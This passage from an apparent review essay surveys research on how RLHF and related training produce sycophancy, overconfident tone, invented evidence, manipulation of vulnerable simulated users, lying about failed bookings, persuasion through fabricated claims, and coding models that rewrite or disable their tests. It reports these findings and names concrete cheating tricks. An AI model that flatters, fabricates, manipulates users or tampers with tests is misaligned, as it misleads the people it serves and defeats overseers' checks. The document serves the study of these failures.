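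Raters who cannot check an answer have to rely partly on how it reads, and a flat statement reads better than a hedged one. Reward models provide indirect evidence of this preference. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers and compared the scores. A sensible reward model would rank the versions in this order:

$$r(\text{correct}) \ge r(\text{correct, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

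All five reward models broke this order by scoring plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. They also often scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged correct one. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was the hedged one.

In another test, the researchers labelled each answer with low, medium or high confidence and checked whether the reward models preferred higher confidence on questions they could answer. The correlation was 0.35 for the best reward model and almost zero for the worst.

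Unlike the bias towards agreement, the bias against hedging was easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues averaged each reward model's internal activations for hedged answers and for plain ones, then removed the difference between the two averages. Afterwards, every reward model still preferred plain answers on questions it ranked correctly, but preferred hedged answers on those it got wrong. The reward models apparently contained some information about their own reliability, which a general bias against hedging had masked. Part of this bias may have come from the reward models' training and not from raters.

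Attempts to remove such a bias can also overcorrect. Developers of several newer reward models tried to stop them from favouring long answers, but the models then penalised length so heavily that they sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one.

Shapira and colleagues' formula holds for any behaviour an answer can show, including hedging. If the starting policy's hedged answers score worse than its plain ones, optimisation makes hedging rarer, which would change the model's tone. Whether the model stays calibrated is a separate question. If it does, answers it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time.

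Earlier work, including OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, found that pretrained models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and become less so after further training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 versions of open models before and after this further training. They measured how far a model's preferred answer led the runner-up in log-probability. Further training multiplied the typical lead by two to twenty, while accuracy on most of the question sets changed by only a few points. The released models typically gave their preferred answer a probability of 0.89 or more, well above their accuracy.

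Preference training accounts for only part of this. In both model families with published intermediate versions, the lead had already grown during supervised fine-tuning, before preference training. Yao and colleagues measured the probabilities of single letters, so their results don't show how confident the models' prose sounded.

When a user replied "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong option, every post-trained version of OLMo-2 abandoned all of the correct answers it had favored by the largest margins. A model can therefore sound certain in its first reply and still drop the answer as soon as the user disagrees.

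### Do pretrained models flatter?

Perez and colleagues (2022) gave models a short biography in which the user stated an opinion, then had them choose between two answers to a question on the same subject. The larger pretrained models strongly favoured the answer that matched the user's opinion, and RLHF made little difference. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found a similar tendency in Google's large pretrained models.

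In *OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size*, nostalgebraist (2023) ran one of Perez and colleagues' tests on OpenAI's pretrained (base) models. One of them, davinci, agreed with the user 53.7% of the time, where 50% would mean no tendency to agree. Some of OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models agreed much more often.

Readers proposed several explanations for the conflict. One noticed that the prompt differed slightly from the original, but correcting it raised davinci's rate only to 56.7% and slightly lowered another model's. Counting the results the way Perez and colleagues had also made little difference. Another reader wondered whether Anthropic's "pretrained" models had already had some training as assistants, but Ethan Perez had ruled this out. The remaining possibility is that the companies' pretrained models differed, perhaps because of their training text.

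Yao and colleagues argue that researchers have been measuring two behaviours under one name, one of which is deference to a claim in the prompt. Every pretrained model they tested moved towards an answer that the prompt attributed to a user or a professor, and moved further for a professor than for a stranger described as unreliable. But the effect was modest. Listing an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of a professor's recommendation.

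The other behaviour is giving up an answer under pressure. When the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three pretrained models that could be tested kept most of their correct answers. The released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly. Yao and colleagues conclude that this behaviour comes from training after pretraining.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for pressure. They measured sycophancy in three open model families at each stage of training, with the following average rates.

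| Test | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a correct answer when challenged | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Both teams tested the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B, so the disagreement must come largely from the tests. Yang and colleagues used written answers and up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals, which appealed to authority and cited sources. In Yao and colleagues' test, the user objected without giving the model a reason to change its answer. When the user named a specific alternative instead, the pretrained Llama model abandoned about half of its correct answers, close to the 59% that Yang and colleagues measured.

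Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is not the main cause of sycophancy, since most of it is already present by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Their models learned from preferences through DPO or a related method, which trains directly on a fixed set of comparisons. The result may not carry over to RLHF, in which the policy generates new answers and training reinforces those the reward model overrates. The result also cannot explain the GPT-4o update, which made an existing assistant noticeably more sycophantic.

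### Chatbot text in the training data

If a recent pretrained model flatters users or takes a confident tone, researchers can no longer conclude that it learned this from people. Web text collected since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 contains many chatbot transcripts. If RLHF made early chatbots flatter their users or sound confident, a newer model can learn these habits by predicting those transcripts. It would then have them before any reward training of its own, and an experimenter who compared it before and after RLHF might find little change.

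Developers also add such text deliberately. OpenAI fine-tunes its models on ideal responses written by people or by existing models. Many developers now mix examples of instructions and answers into the last part of pretraining, so even a "base" model may have had some training as an assistant.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 saved versions of 30 open models. They gave each version a short moral story and an answer presented as its own earlier reply, such as that the action was wrong. They measured how much more often it changed this answer when the user disagreed than when the user made a neutral remark. For OLMo-3 7B, the difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, just after instruction examples entered the training data.

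The timing suggests that the model learned to yield from text about assistants rather than ordinary web pages. Other models did not follow this pattern. Apertus 8B yielded little until supervised fine-tuning, although its pretraining data included some instruction-style text, and K2-Horizon yielded from the first version that Huang and Cai could test. In most of the 30 models, the behaviour was present before post-training, which strengthened it in some and weakened it in others.

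Post-training had a clearer effect on which questions made a model give in. A pretrained model's behaviour did little to predict where the released version would give in, beyond what its answers to neutral remarks already predicted. The version saved after preference training predicted this well. For Tülu-3 8B, it removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, compared with 19% for a different assistant built from the same pretrained model. The average rate can therefore stay flat during preference training while the model's behaviour changes substantially.

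Models trained before ChatGPT's release mostly avoid this confusion because they saw little chatbot text. Anthropic's and Google's early pretrained models agreed with users, while OpenAI's davinci barely did, so human text alone can apparently teach some flattery but does not always. A direct test would be to pretrain the same model twice, with and without chatbot text, and measure flattery before any further training.

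## Plausible but wrong arguments

Flattery works on people who already hold an opinion, but to convince someone without one of a wrong answer, a model needs an argument that looks sound. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches a model to produce such arguments and concluded that it does. A re-examination in December 2025 found flaws in the training setup that change what the result means.

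### The reading and programming tasks

In the reading task, the policy answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens from the QuALITY dataset. Each question had two possible answers, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the policy had to choose one and argue for it. In the programming task, it wrote Python programs for problems from the APPS collection. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average.

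Wen and colleagues used Llama 2 for the reading task and DeepSeek-Coder for the programming task, both with 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them on example solutions. They then trained the reading model against two reward models in separate runs. One reward model was trained on people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY passages, and the other was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena.

The researchers had no large set of human verdicts for programming, so they built a judge that imitated how raters check code. In a pilot study, raters had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The judge therefore gave full reward to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Its verdicts correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63).

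People then evaluated the model's answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after reward training. The 35 raters for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes per program and could write tests and run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew which version of the model had written an answer.

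| Task and judge used in training | Change in approval (points) | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, QuALITY reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column gives the raters' false-positive rate on questions that both policies got wrong. It rose by 24.1 points with the QuALITY reward model and by 18.3 points in programming. Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on abrupt changes in trained policies, reports a change in correctness of −1.8 points with the Chatbot Arena reward model. With the QuALITY reward model, raters ended up wrong more often than chance.

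The raters were still careful when they judged the trained policy's output. On the reading task, they used their full three minutes both before and after the policy was trained. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Even so, between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setup, made more errors on the trained policy's output.

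Wen and colleagues also trained policies on the true reward, based only on whether the answer was correct. Correctness rose, and the false-positive rate rose much less than in the main runs. In the reading task, nothing rewarded a good argument, so the arguments stayed generally unconvincing and raters tended to answer that they were unsure. The large increase in convincing wrong answers in the main runs therefore depended on the judge that supplied the reward as well as on reinforcement learning.

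### What the trained policies wrote

Before reward training, the reading policy already invented evidence, but some of it was irrelevant or made no sense. Its arguments for wrong answers also often contradicted themselves. For example, one began by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B. After training, the policy argued more consistently for one answer, and raters found its invented evidence more convincing.

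One question was about redirecting money to open-access journals, which are free to read. Both policies wrongly answered that publishers would gain funds. The starting policy gave a vague argument that publishers could invest the money they would have made from subscriptions. The trained policy produced what looked like quotations from the passage, including researchers' names, dates and a gain of $16 billion a year for the US economy. Wen and colleagues describe these statistics as fabricated, but a rater gave them as a reason for agreeing with the answer.

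The trained policy also used real quotations selectively. Another question was whether the Belphins, characters in a science-fiction story, were robots or aliens. They were robots, but both policies answered that they were aliens and quoted the story in support. A rater noticed that the starting policy's quotation did not support its answer, but the trained policy's quotations seemed to.

In programming, raters wrote three to five tests. The trained policy's wrong programs could pass all of them, although the policy had never seen them, while the starting policy's wrong programs typically failed the first one. One problem asked whether a cinema clerk who starts with no cash can give everyone in a queue the right change. The starting policy's program looked up earlier customers without checking that there were any, and raters easily spotted the mistake. The trained policy's program had no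 such obvious flaw. It passed all five of its rater's tests, and the rater wrongly accepted it.

The trained policy's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so raters relied more on tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the trained policy's program passed 26.8% of the full test set and the starting policy's passed 58.3%. Only the trained policy's program fooled its rater, because the other was laid out so clearly that its error was easy to find.

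These programs passed because the raters checked code much as the judge did, whereas the invented statistics gave raters a reason to believe the answer.

### A judge that never saw the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) used the original code to repeat the study's reading experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward model. The reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as before. But each trained policy gave the same answer, either "A" or "B", about 98% of the time.

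This led them to inspect the code, which cut each passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions. It classified 88.6% of the training passages and 86.4% of the validation passages as insufficient.

The reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's answer with its argument, but not the passage, so it couldn't distinguish a genuine quotation from an invented one. Wen and colleagues' table of training data lists the reward models' inputs without the passage, but it leaves the passage out of the policy's inputs too, so readers could easily have missed the problem.

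Chandna and colleagues gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, switching to Llama 3.1 8B to handle the longer inputs. They also had the policy reason before answering instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions to emphasise evidence and checked quotations. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%. The policy now earned more reward by answering correctly more often, and the exploit disappeared.

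In another run, the team kept the new model and instructions but shortened the policy's passages and again withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage mattered for learning to answer correctly. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text was therefore not enough to produce that pattern alone, although Chandna and colleagues' summary attributes the pattern entirely to it. The old model or the old instructions must also have contributed, but the team had too little computing power to find out which.

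Chandna and colleagues' test for the exploit was also narrow, since it required accuracy to fall. A policy that guesses between two answers is already right about half the time, and it can become much more convincing without becoming less accurate. Detecting this requires human raters, and they did not rerun the human study. In the original experiment, too, accuracy hardly changed, but the effect on raters was large. Nobody has yet tested whether the repaired policy's remaining errors are more convincing than those it made before training.

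The programming experiment is the stronger part of the original evidence because its flaws were less serious. Its code cut off about 35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with these flaws fixed, but they would be somewhat surprised if they explained most of the effect.

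### The original team's reply

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the re-examination on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that the reward models' flaws were part of the design, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to simulate people with too little time to check a long article. They still call the deception unintended, because they did not prompt the policy to deceive anyone, train it on deceptive examples or explicitly reward deception. They also point out that popular training software often truncates text and that many companies may lack the computing power for long inputs.

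The reply describes the study as a model organism, meaning a model that researchers set up to show a problem so they can study it. But the 2024 paper had presented its setup as standard practice, and a commenter on LessWrong noted that later papers had cited it as an example of the problem arising naturally.

The comparison with hurried people is also imperfect, because raters in the human study could consult the passage for three minutes and so had more information than the reward model. Wen and colleagues cite earlier debate research in which human judges did not see the full text either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help, such as a tool that checked quotations.

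### When only persuasion pays

A simple model shows why access to the passage matters. Suppose the policy chooses the correct answer with probability $q$, and its argument has persuasiveness $s$. Let its average reward be

$$\bar{R} = a\,q + b\,s$$

where $a$ measures how much the judge rewards correctness and $b$ how much it rewards a convincing argument. A judge that can't see the passage has no way to reward correctness directly, so $a$ is close to zero. A policy that can't see the passage has little chance of raising $q$ much above one half. If either one lacks the passage, training can increase the reward mainly through $s$. If both have it, the policy can also earn more by reading carefully.

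Chandna and colleagues gave the passage to the policy and the judge at the same time, so their experiment can't show whose lack of information mattered more. Without the passage, the policy probably guessed wrong more often and the judge probably had less chance of noticing, which would raise both factors in exposure.

Repairing the experiment does not make $b$ zero. When a question is too hard for both the policy and the judge, a convincing argument is still the easiest way to earn reward. This is consistent with Lyu and colleagues' finding that their policy exploited its judge only on hard problems. *When Your AIs Deceive You* proves that deception is one of two ways RLHF can fail when raters see only part of what happened.

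The single-letter habit complicates the idea that language models' exploits look human. The starting policy that Wen and colleagues released with their code already answered "B" 88.5% of the time, which they had not known. A judge who couldn't see the passage had no reason to penalise this habit. A student who hadn't done the reading might also answer "B" to every question, but would be unlikely to write a separate, confident essay defending each answer. A reader of a single answer would see a fluent argument and could discover the habit only by comparing many answers.

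### Feedback from users

The raters in Wen and colleagues' study were paid annotators with no personal stake in the answers they judged. Companies also train on feedback from users, as OpenAI did for the GPT-4o update. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what a model can learn from such feedback.

Language models simulated the users, because repeatedly deploying a manipulative chatbot to real people would have been costly and possibly unethical. The chatbot started as Llama 3 8B, which had already been trained for safety. In each round it talked to simulated users who rated its replies, and training made replies from the best-rated conversations more likely and those from the worst-rated less likely.

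In one scenario, the user asked the policy to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give the policy bad ratings when it mentioned the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether they should travel at all. When users asked for advice about a risky activity, it learned to leave out the drawbacks. In political conversations, it learned to agree with even the most extreme views.

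The starting policy almost never behaved in these ways, except in some conversations about risky activities, but harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues suggest that training responded to small differences between harmless replies that happened to affect their ratings. If so, graded feedback led the policy to harmful behaviour in small steps.

In a therapy-like scenario, the researchers assumed that most users would prefer sound advice to encouragement of a harmful habit. They made only 2% of users gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded encouragement. The policy learned to encourage the habit in these users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It recognised them from background notes supplied with the conversation, and still encouraged them when the notes did not describe them as gullible.

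The policy could do this because it had information about the user who would rate it. Suppose 90% of vulnerable users and 10% of others approve of encouragement, while 30% of vulnerable users and 80% of others approve of good advice. If 2% of users are vulnerable and the policy cannot identify them, encouragement gets 11.6% approval and good advice gets 79%, so training favours good advice for everyone. If the policy can identify the vulnerable users, it gets more approval by encouraging them and giving everyone else good advice. Overall approval rises only to 80.2%, so a company watching the average would hardly notice.

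Annotators usually judge replies to someone else's prompt, so the prompt contains no information about them. The policy can therefore exploit only weaknesses that many annotators share, such as lack of time or a tendency to trust statistics. However, Williams and colleagues point out that annotators who hold the conversation themselves, as they did for the hh-rlhf dataset, may reveal enough for a policy to adapt to them.

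The researchers tried two ways to prevent the manipulation. Adding ordinary safety examples had little effect, even at up to 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, this filtering stopped the policy from lying about successful bookings, but the policy then learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to detect. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after training.

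When the researchers let the trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. People make similar excuses, but a model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of how it arrives at a reply.

The main weakness of this study is that language models provided all the feedback. Williams and colleagues call the risky-activity scenario unrealistic, but argue that a small share of vulnerable users would be enough for the problem to arise. They cited Wen and colleagues' human study as support, though flaws in its reading task make it weaker evidence. Micah Carroll, who helped lead the work on user feedback, also co-wrote the re-examination. In it, he and his colleagues accept that optimising for user feedback has led production systems to mislead people, and their doubts concern standard RLHF with annotators.

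### Models trained to persuade

Persuasion was an exploit in all these experiments, but it was the goal in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). In that study, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the results with those of a control group.

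To make some models more persuasive, the team trained a reward model on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. They used it for best-of-n sampling from two Llama models, choosing among at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This increased the average persuasive effect by 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

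Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the policy, and with 12 candidates it shifts the distribution of replies by at most about 1.6 nats per turn. Replies close to what the models ordinarily wrote were therefore enough to reduce accuracy slightly.

The researchers also fine-tuned the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. This had no clear effect on how persuasive the models were, but it increased the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points. By contrast, selecting replies for their predicted persuasiveness made the models less accurate.

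The difference between two versions of GPT-4o was larger. The version from March 2025 was 3.50 points more persuasive than the one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute this to changes in post-training. OpenAI does not disclose the details of that training, so we can't tell from this result which part was responsible.

The most persuasive strategy was to supply a lot of information. Models instructed to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. When instructed to use facts, the newer GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

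The false claims seem to have been a by-product of supplying more facts. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use made-up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 points, but it did not become more persuasive. Conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. A model pushed to supply more facts probably runs out of those it has learned reliably and fills the gaps with plausible inventions.

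Overwhelming someone with facts is a familiar human tactic, though few people could produce 25 checkable claims in a conversation of about nine minutes. The combinations of model, training and instructions that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and 29.7% of the claims they produced were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%.

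Tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.43 points on average. This doesn't necessarily contradict Williams and colleagues' finding that policies adapt to vulnerable users. The simulated users in that study differed in which advice they rewarded, whereas the political models pushed everyone they spoke to about an issue towards a position chosen in advance. Knowing more about the person may matter less in that case.

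*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) went further and trained the policy itself with reinforcement learning. Rewarding the policy only for how far it shifted people's beliefs substantially increased misaligned behaviour, including fabrication. Some of the fabrication was deception and some was hallucination, in which a model produces false information without aiming to mislead. Combining explicit guidance on strategy, a stronger starting policy and a reward that also took account of how the model persuaded people improved both its behaviour and its persuasiveness, so the loss of honesty was avoidable.

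## Separating the effect of the starting model from the effect of the judge

The circling boat and the flattering chatbot differ in both their starting model and their judge. The boat's policy started from random behaviour and was scored by a program, while the chatbot's started from a model trained on human text and was scored by human preferences. Comparing the two can't show which difference made the chatbot's exploit look human. For that we also need an agent that starts from random behaviour and is scored by people, and a language model scored by a program.

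| | Program as judge | People as judge, directly or through a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | Boats that circle for points, Q\*bert agents that trigger a bug | A robot hand that only seemed to hold a ball |
| Pretrained start | Coding models that rewrite their tests | Flattery, confident tone, invented evidence |

Each cell comes from a different task, so the table alone is weak evidence. The robot could only move its joints, while the coding models could edit files, which may explain some of the contrast. Experiments that keep the reward fixed and change only the starting policy are more informative.

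### The robot hand

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) introduced the method behind RLHF in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Raters compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of an agent rather than written answers. The agents started with randomly initialized networks and had no human demonstrations to copy.

OpenAI's announcement of the work described a simulated robot whose task was to grasp an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it looked to the raters as if it was holding the object. It had no prior from human behaviour or human text, so an agent can learn to fool people without one.

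Geometry probably made the illusion easy to find. A camera shows every point along a line of sight at the same spot on the screen. If the hand could stop anywhere along half a metre of that line, but could reach the ball from only five centimetres of it, nine in ten of the positions that looked right would be wrong. A real grasp also requires the fingers to close. Raters probably preferred clips in which the hand looked closer to the ball, so the agent could have learned the illusion gradually.

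The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped raters judge depth. This lowered the raters' false-positive rate without changing the robot's starting policy.

OpenAI presented the hand as an illustration and gave no figures for how often such exploits occurred. Still, one clear case is enough to show that a random start can lead to an exploit that works on people. The hand "persuades" only in a thin sense, because it exploits a limit of human vision and gives the rater no reason to believe anything.

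### Test tampering

Test tampering means changing the tests, or the code that runs them, so that a wrong program passes. *From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) studied how it develops in two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The models solved programming problems and earned 0.5 points if their code compiled and 3 more if it passed every test. They could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, though no prompt suggested it.

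A large share of responses rewrote the test function from the first step. Most of these attempts failed because the models' own solutions didn't satisfy the assertions in the new tests. An assertion is a line that stops the program with an error when a stated condition is false. After about ten steps, the models mostly went back to trying to solve the problems, with little success. From about step 25, they rewrote the test function again, this time filling it with print statements that could not fail, and tampering soon dominated. Both models went through the same three phases in all five runs. Gupta and Joshi report that by the end, Phi-4-mini tampered in 99.9% of responses and solved 1.2% of problems when it had no access to the tests.

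A policy that picked tokens at random would almost never have written a working test function. The pretrained models wrote such functions at once.

Wu and Tang describe the early rewrites as failed hacks, but they may not have been attempts to cheat. Programmers often write a few assertions to go with a new function, and a model trained on their code could do the same. Further training would then have turned this habit into an exploit by removing the assertions that could fail.

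The models' internal activity is at least consistent with this. Wu and Tang used pairs of sentences about everyday matters to find directions in the models' activations that corresponded to taking shortcuts, deception and awareness of being evaluated. The shortcut direction correlated most closely with tampering. A response that tampered scored higher on it than one that did not about 97% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The deception and evaluation-awareness directions correlated with tampering less consistently. These are correlations, but they suggest that the models were not representing an evaluator they had to mislead.

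The models' tampering also depended on how much reward they could earn honestly. When given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them and never returned to tampering, but the Llama model solved fewer and did return. When the researchers limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update, both models switched to successful tampering sooner. Lyu and colleagues' policy likewise exploited its judge only on hard problems.

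Because the model was pretrained, it wrote code that a person can read and recognize as an exploit. The judge ran whatever code it received, so the code didn't have to persuade anyone.

### Rewards that carry no information

One way to isolate the effect of the starting policy is to decide each reward by coin toss. Every pattern of response then earns the same reward on average, so $r_i - \bar{R}$ is zero for all of them and the growth equation predicts no change apart from random drift. Any consistent change must come from the starting policy and the details of the training algorithm.

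Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these effects in *Spurious Rewards*. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards. The Qwen model had an unusual habit of reasoning in Python code that it could not run, and the share of its answers containing such code rose from 65% to more than 90% under spurious rewards.

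Much of the gain may have come from memorized test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave the same Qwen model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the remaining text word for word 54.6% of the time and answered 53.6% of the unfinished problems correctly. For Llama3.1-8B, the rates were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen's rate of exact completion fell to zero on a set of problems released after the model. The researchers then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Training on these with correct rewards steadily improved the Qwen model, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain.

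The gain also depends on how the starting model is measured. The Qwen base models did much worse when the prompt used the official chat format, which they had not seen in pretraining. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent improvement only raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the score it could already reach without that format.

Memorised problems can't be the whole explanation, though. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also used newly generated problems, and random rewards sometimes produced large gains on them. They compared versions of one model, OLMo-2 7B, from different points in its pretraining. Early versions barely improved even when rewarded for correct answers. Later ones improved when rewarded for correct answers, but hardly at all when rewarded at random. With versions from the last stage of pretraining, which uses more carefully chosen text,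 some runs with random rewards reached high accuracy too.

Their most careful experiment compared a version from just before that last stage with one from shortly after the stage began. Each version wrote a set of responses. The researchers assigned random rewards to the responses, then trained both versions on identical copies of each set. Each row of the table covers 16 runs.

| Responses written by | Version trained | Accuracy before (%) | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy (%) |
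|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later version | Later | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The run that reached 80.0% was an outlier. It gained 66.5 points, but the average gain over all 16 runs was 4.5, so the other fifteen gained only about 0.4 points on average. When the later version trained on its own responses, the improvement was spread across more runs.

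Even so, this suggests that the prior affects more than what the policy samples. Both versions trained on the same samples with the same rewards, yet they learned different amounts. The starting network also affects how training on one response changes all the others. Two OLMo versions that both began at 3.5% accuracy on synthetic arithmetic reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards, so a policy's success rate before training can be a poor guide to how much it will learn.

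In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced every maths question with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, training with random rewards raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as high as 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random tokens, accuracy never rose above 23%. Apparently, an instruction that elicits familiar behaviour was enough for training to strengthen that behaviour in some runs.

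These gains aren't exploits, since the models got better at maths, but they suggest that the judge doesn't always explain a model's habits. If a model becomes wordier or more confident during RLHF, raters may have favoured that style, or training may have strengthened a style the model already tended towards. A control run with random rewards could help distinguish between these explanations.

### Inherited exploits

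A second approach keeps the flawed judge and changes only the data the policy was trained on beforehand. The models in *Countdown-Code* had to combine a list of numbers to reach a target, using each number once. They received one file with the problem and another with the test, and they could rewrite both. The fine-tuning examples came from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution. The researchers kept every example that passed the test, as developers commonly do, so successful cheats remained in the training data.

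Gupta and Joshi report that none of the six models they tested learned to exploit the test heavily from reinforcement learning alone, but two of them, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, did so after this fine-tuning. Both hardly ever cheated when reinforcement learning began, and at their peak they cheated in 80% to 90% of responses. Two smaller models cheated in fewer than 20%.

The examples seem to have passed on a method of cheating as well as a tendency to cheat. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B made the test always return "true", which was one of o4-mini's tricks. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, never altered the test and instead changed the target to a number it could reach. The two models differ in size, so the examples may not explain the whole difference, but their methods barely overlapped.

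The share of cheating examples may matter more than their number. In a separate experiment, Llama-3.2-3B cheated in about 80% of responses after training on 2,000 examples, of which 100 (5%) showed cheating. In the main experiment, it saw about 187 cheating examples among some 15,600 (about 1.2%) and cheated in fewer than 20% of responses. The larger set also contained far more honest solutions, which may have limited the cheating.

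Text that merely describes an exploit can be enough for a model to learn to use it during reinforcement learning. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) further trained a pretrained Anthropic model on invented documents about ways to cheat on coding tests. One trick makes a program exit with the code that signals success before any test can fail. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic had used in production and that were vulnerable to these tricks. The model learned to use them, and at the same time its behaviour got worse on six tests of broader misalignment.

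The researchers' comparison run used the same tasks but discouraged cheating. It changed the reward instead of the starting policy, so it provides little evidence of what the documents contributed. *Countdown-Code* provides better evidence because it reports training with and without the contaminated examples under the same flawed test.

A language model can also pick up an exploit from its prompt, without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could read a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted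 cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record.

Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". When an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down, 34% still cheated, which is close to the rate with an empty record. How likely a language model is to use an exploit therefore depends on the text in front of it, and a single example can raise that likelihood more than many steps of training would.

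### Diplomacy with and without human games

Diplomacy, a board game about alliances in Europe before the First World War, is a comparison in which nobody cheats. Seven players submit their moves simultaneously, and none can win without some cooperation. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages, so they must infer one another's intentions from their moves.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent from a random start, using only self-play. It became better than strong human players in a two-player version of the game, but in the seven-player game its way of playing was incompatible with that of agents whose training had begun from human games. An agent with one opponent can succeed by finding moves that nobody can beat, but with seven players success also depends on what the others expect, and self-play had produced different expectations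 from those formed by human games.

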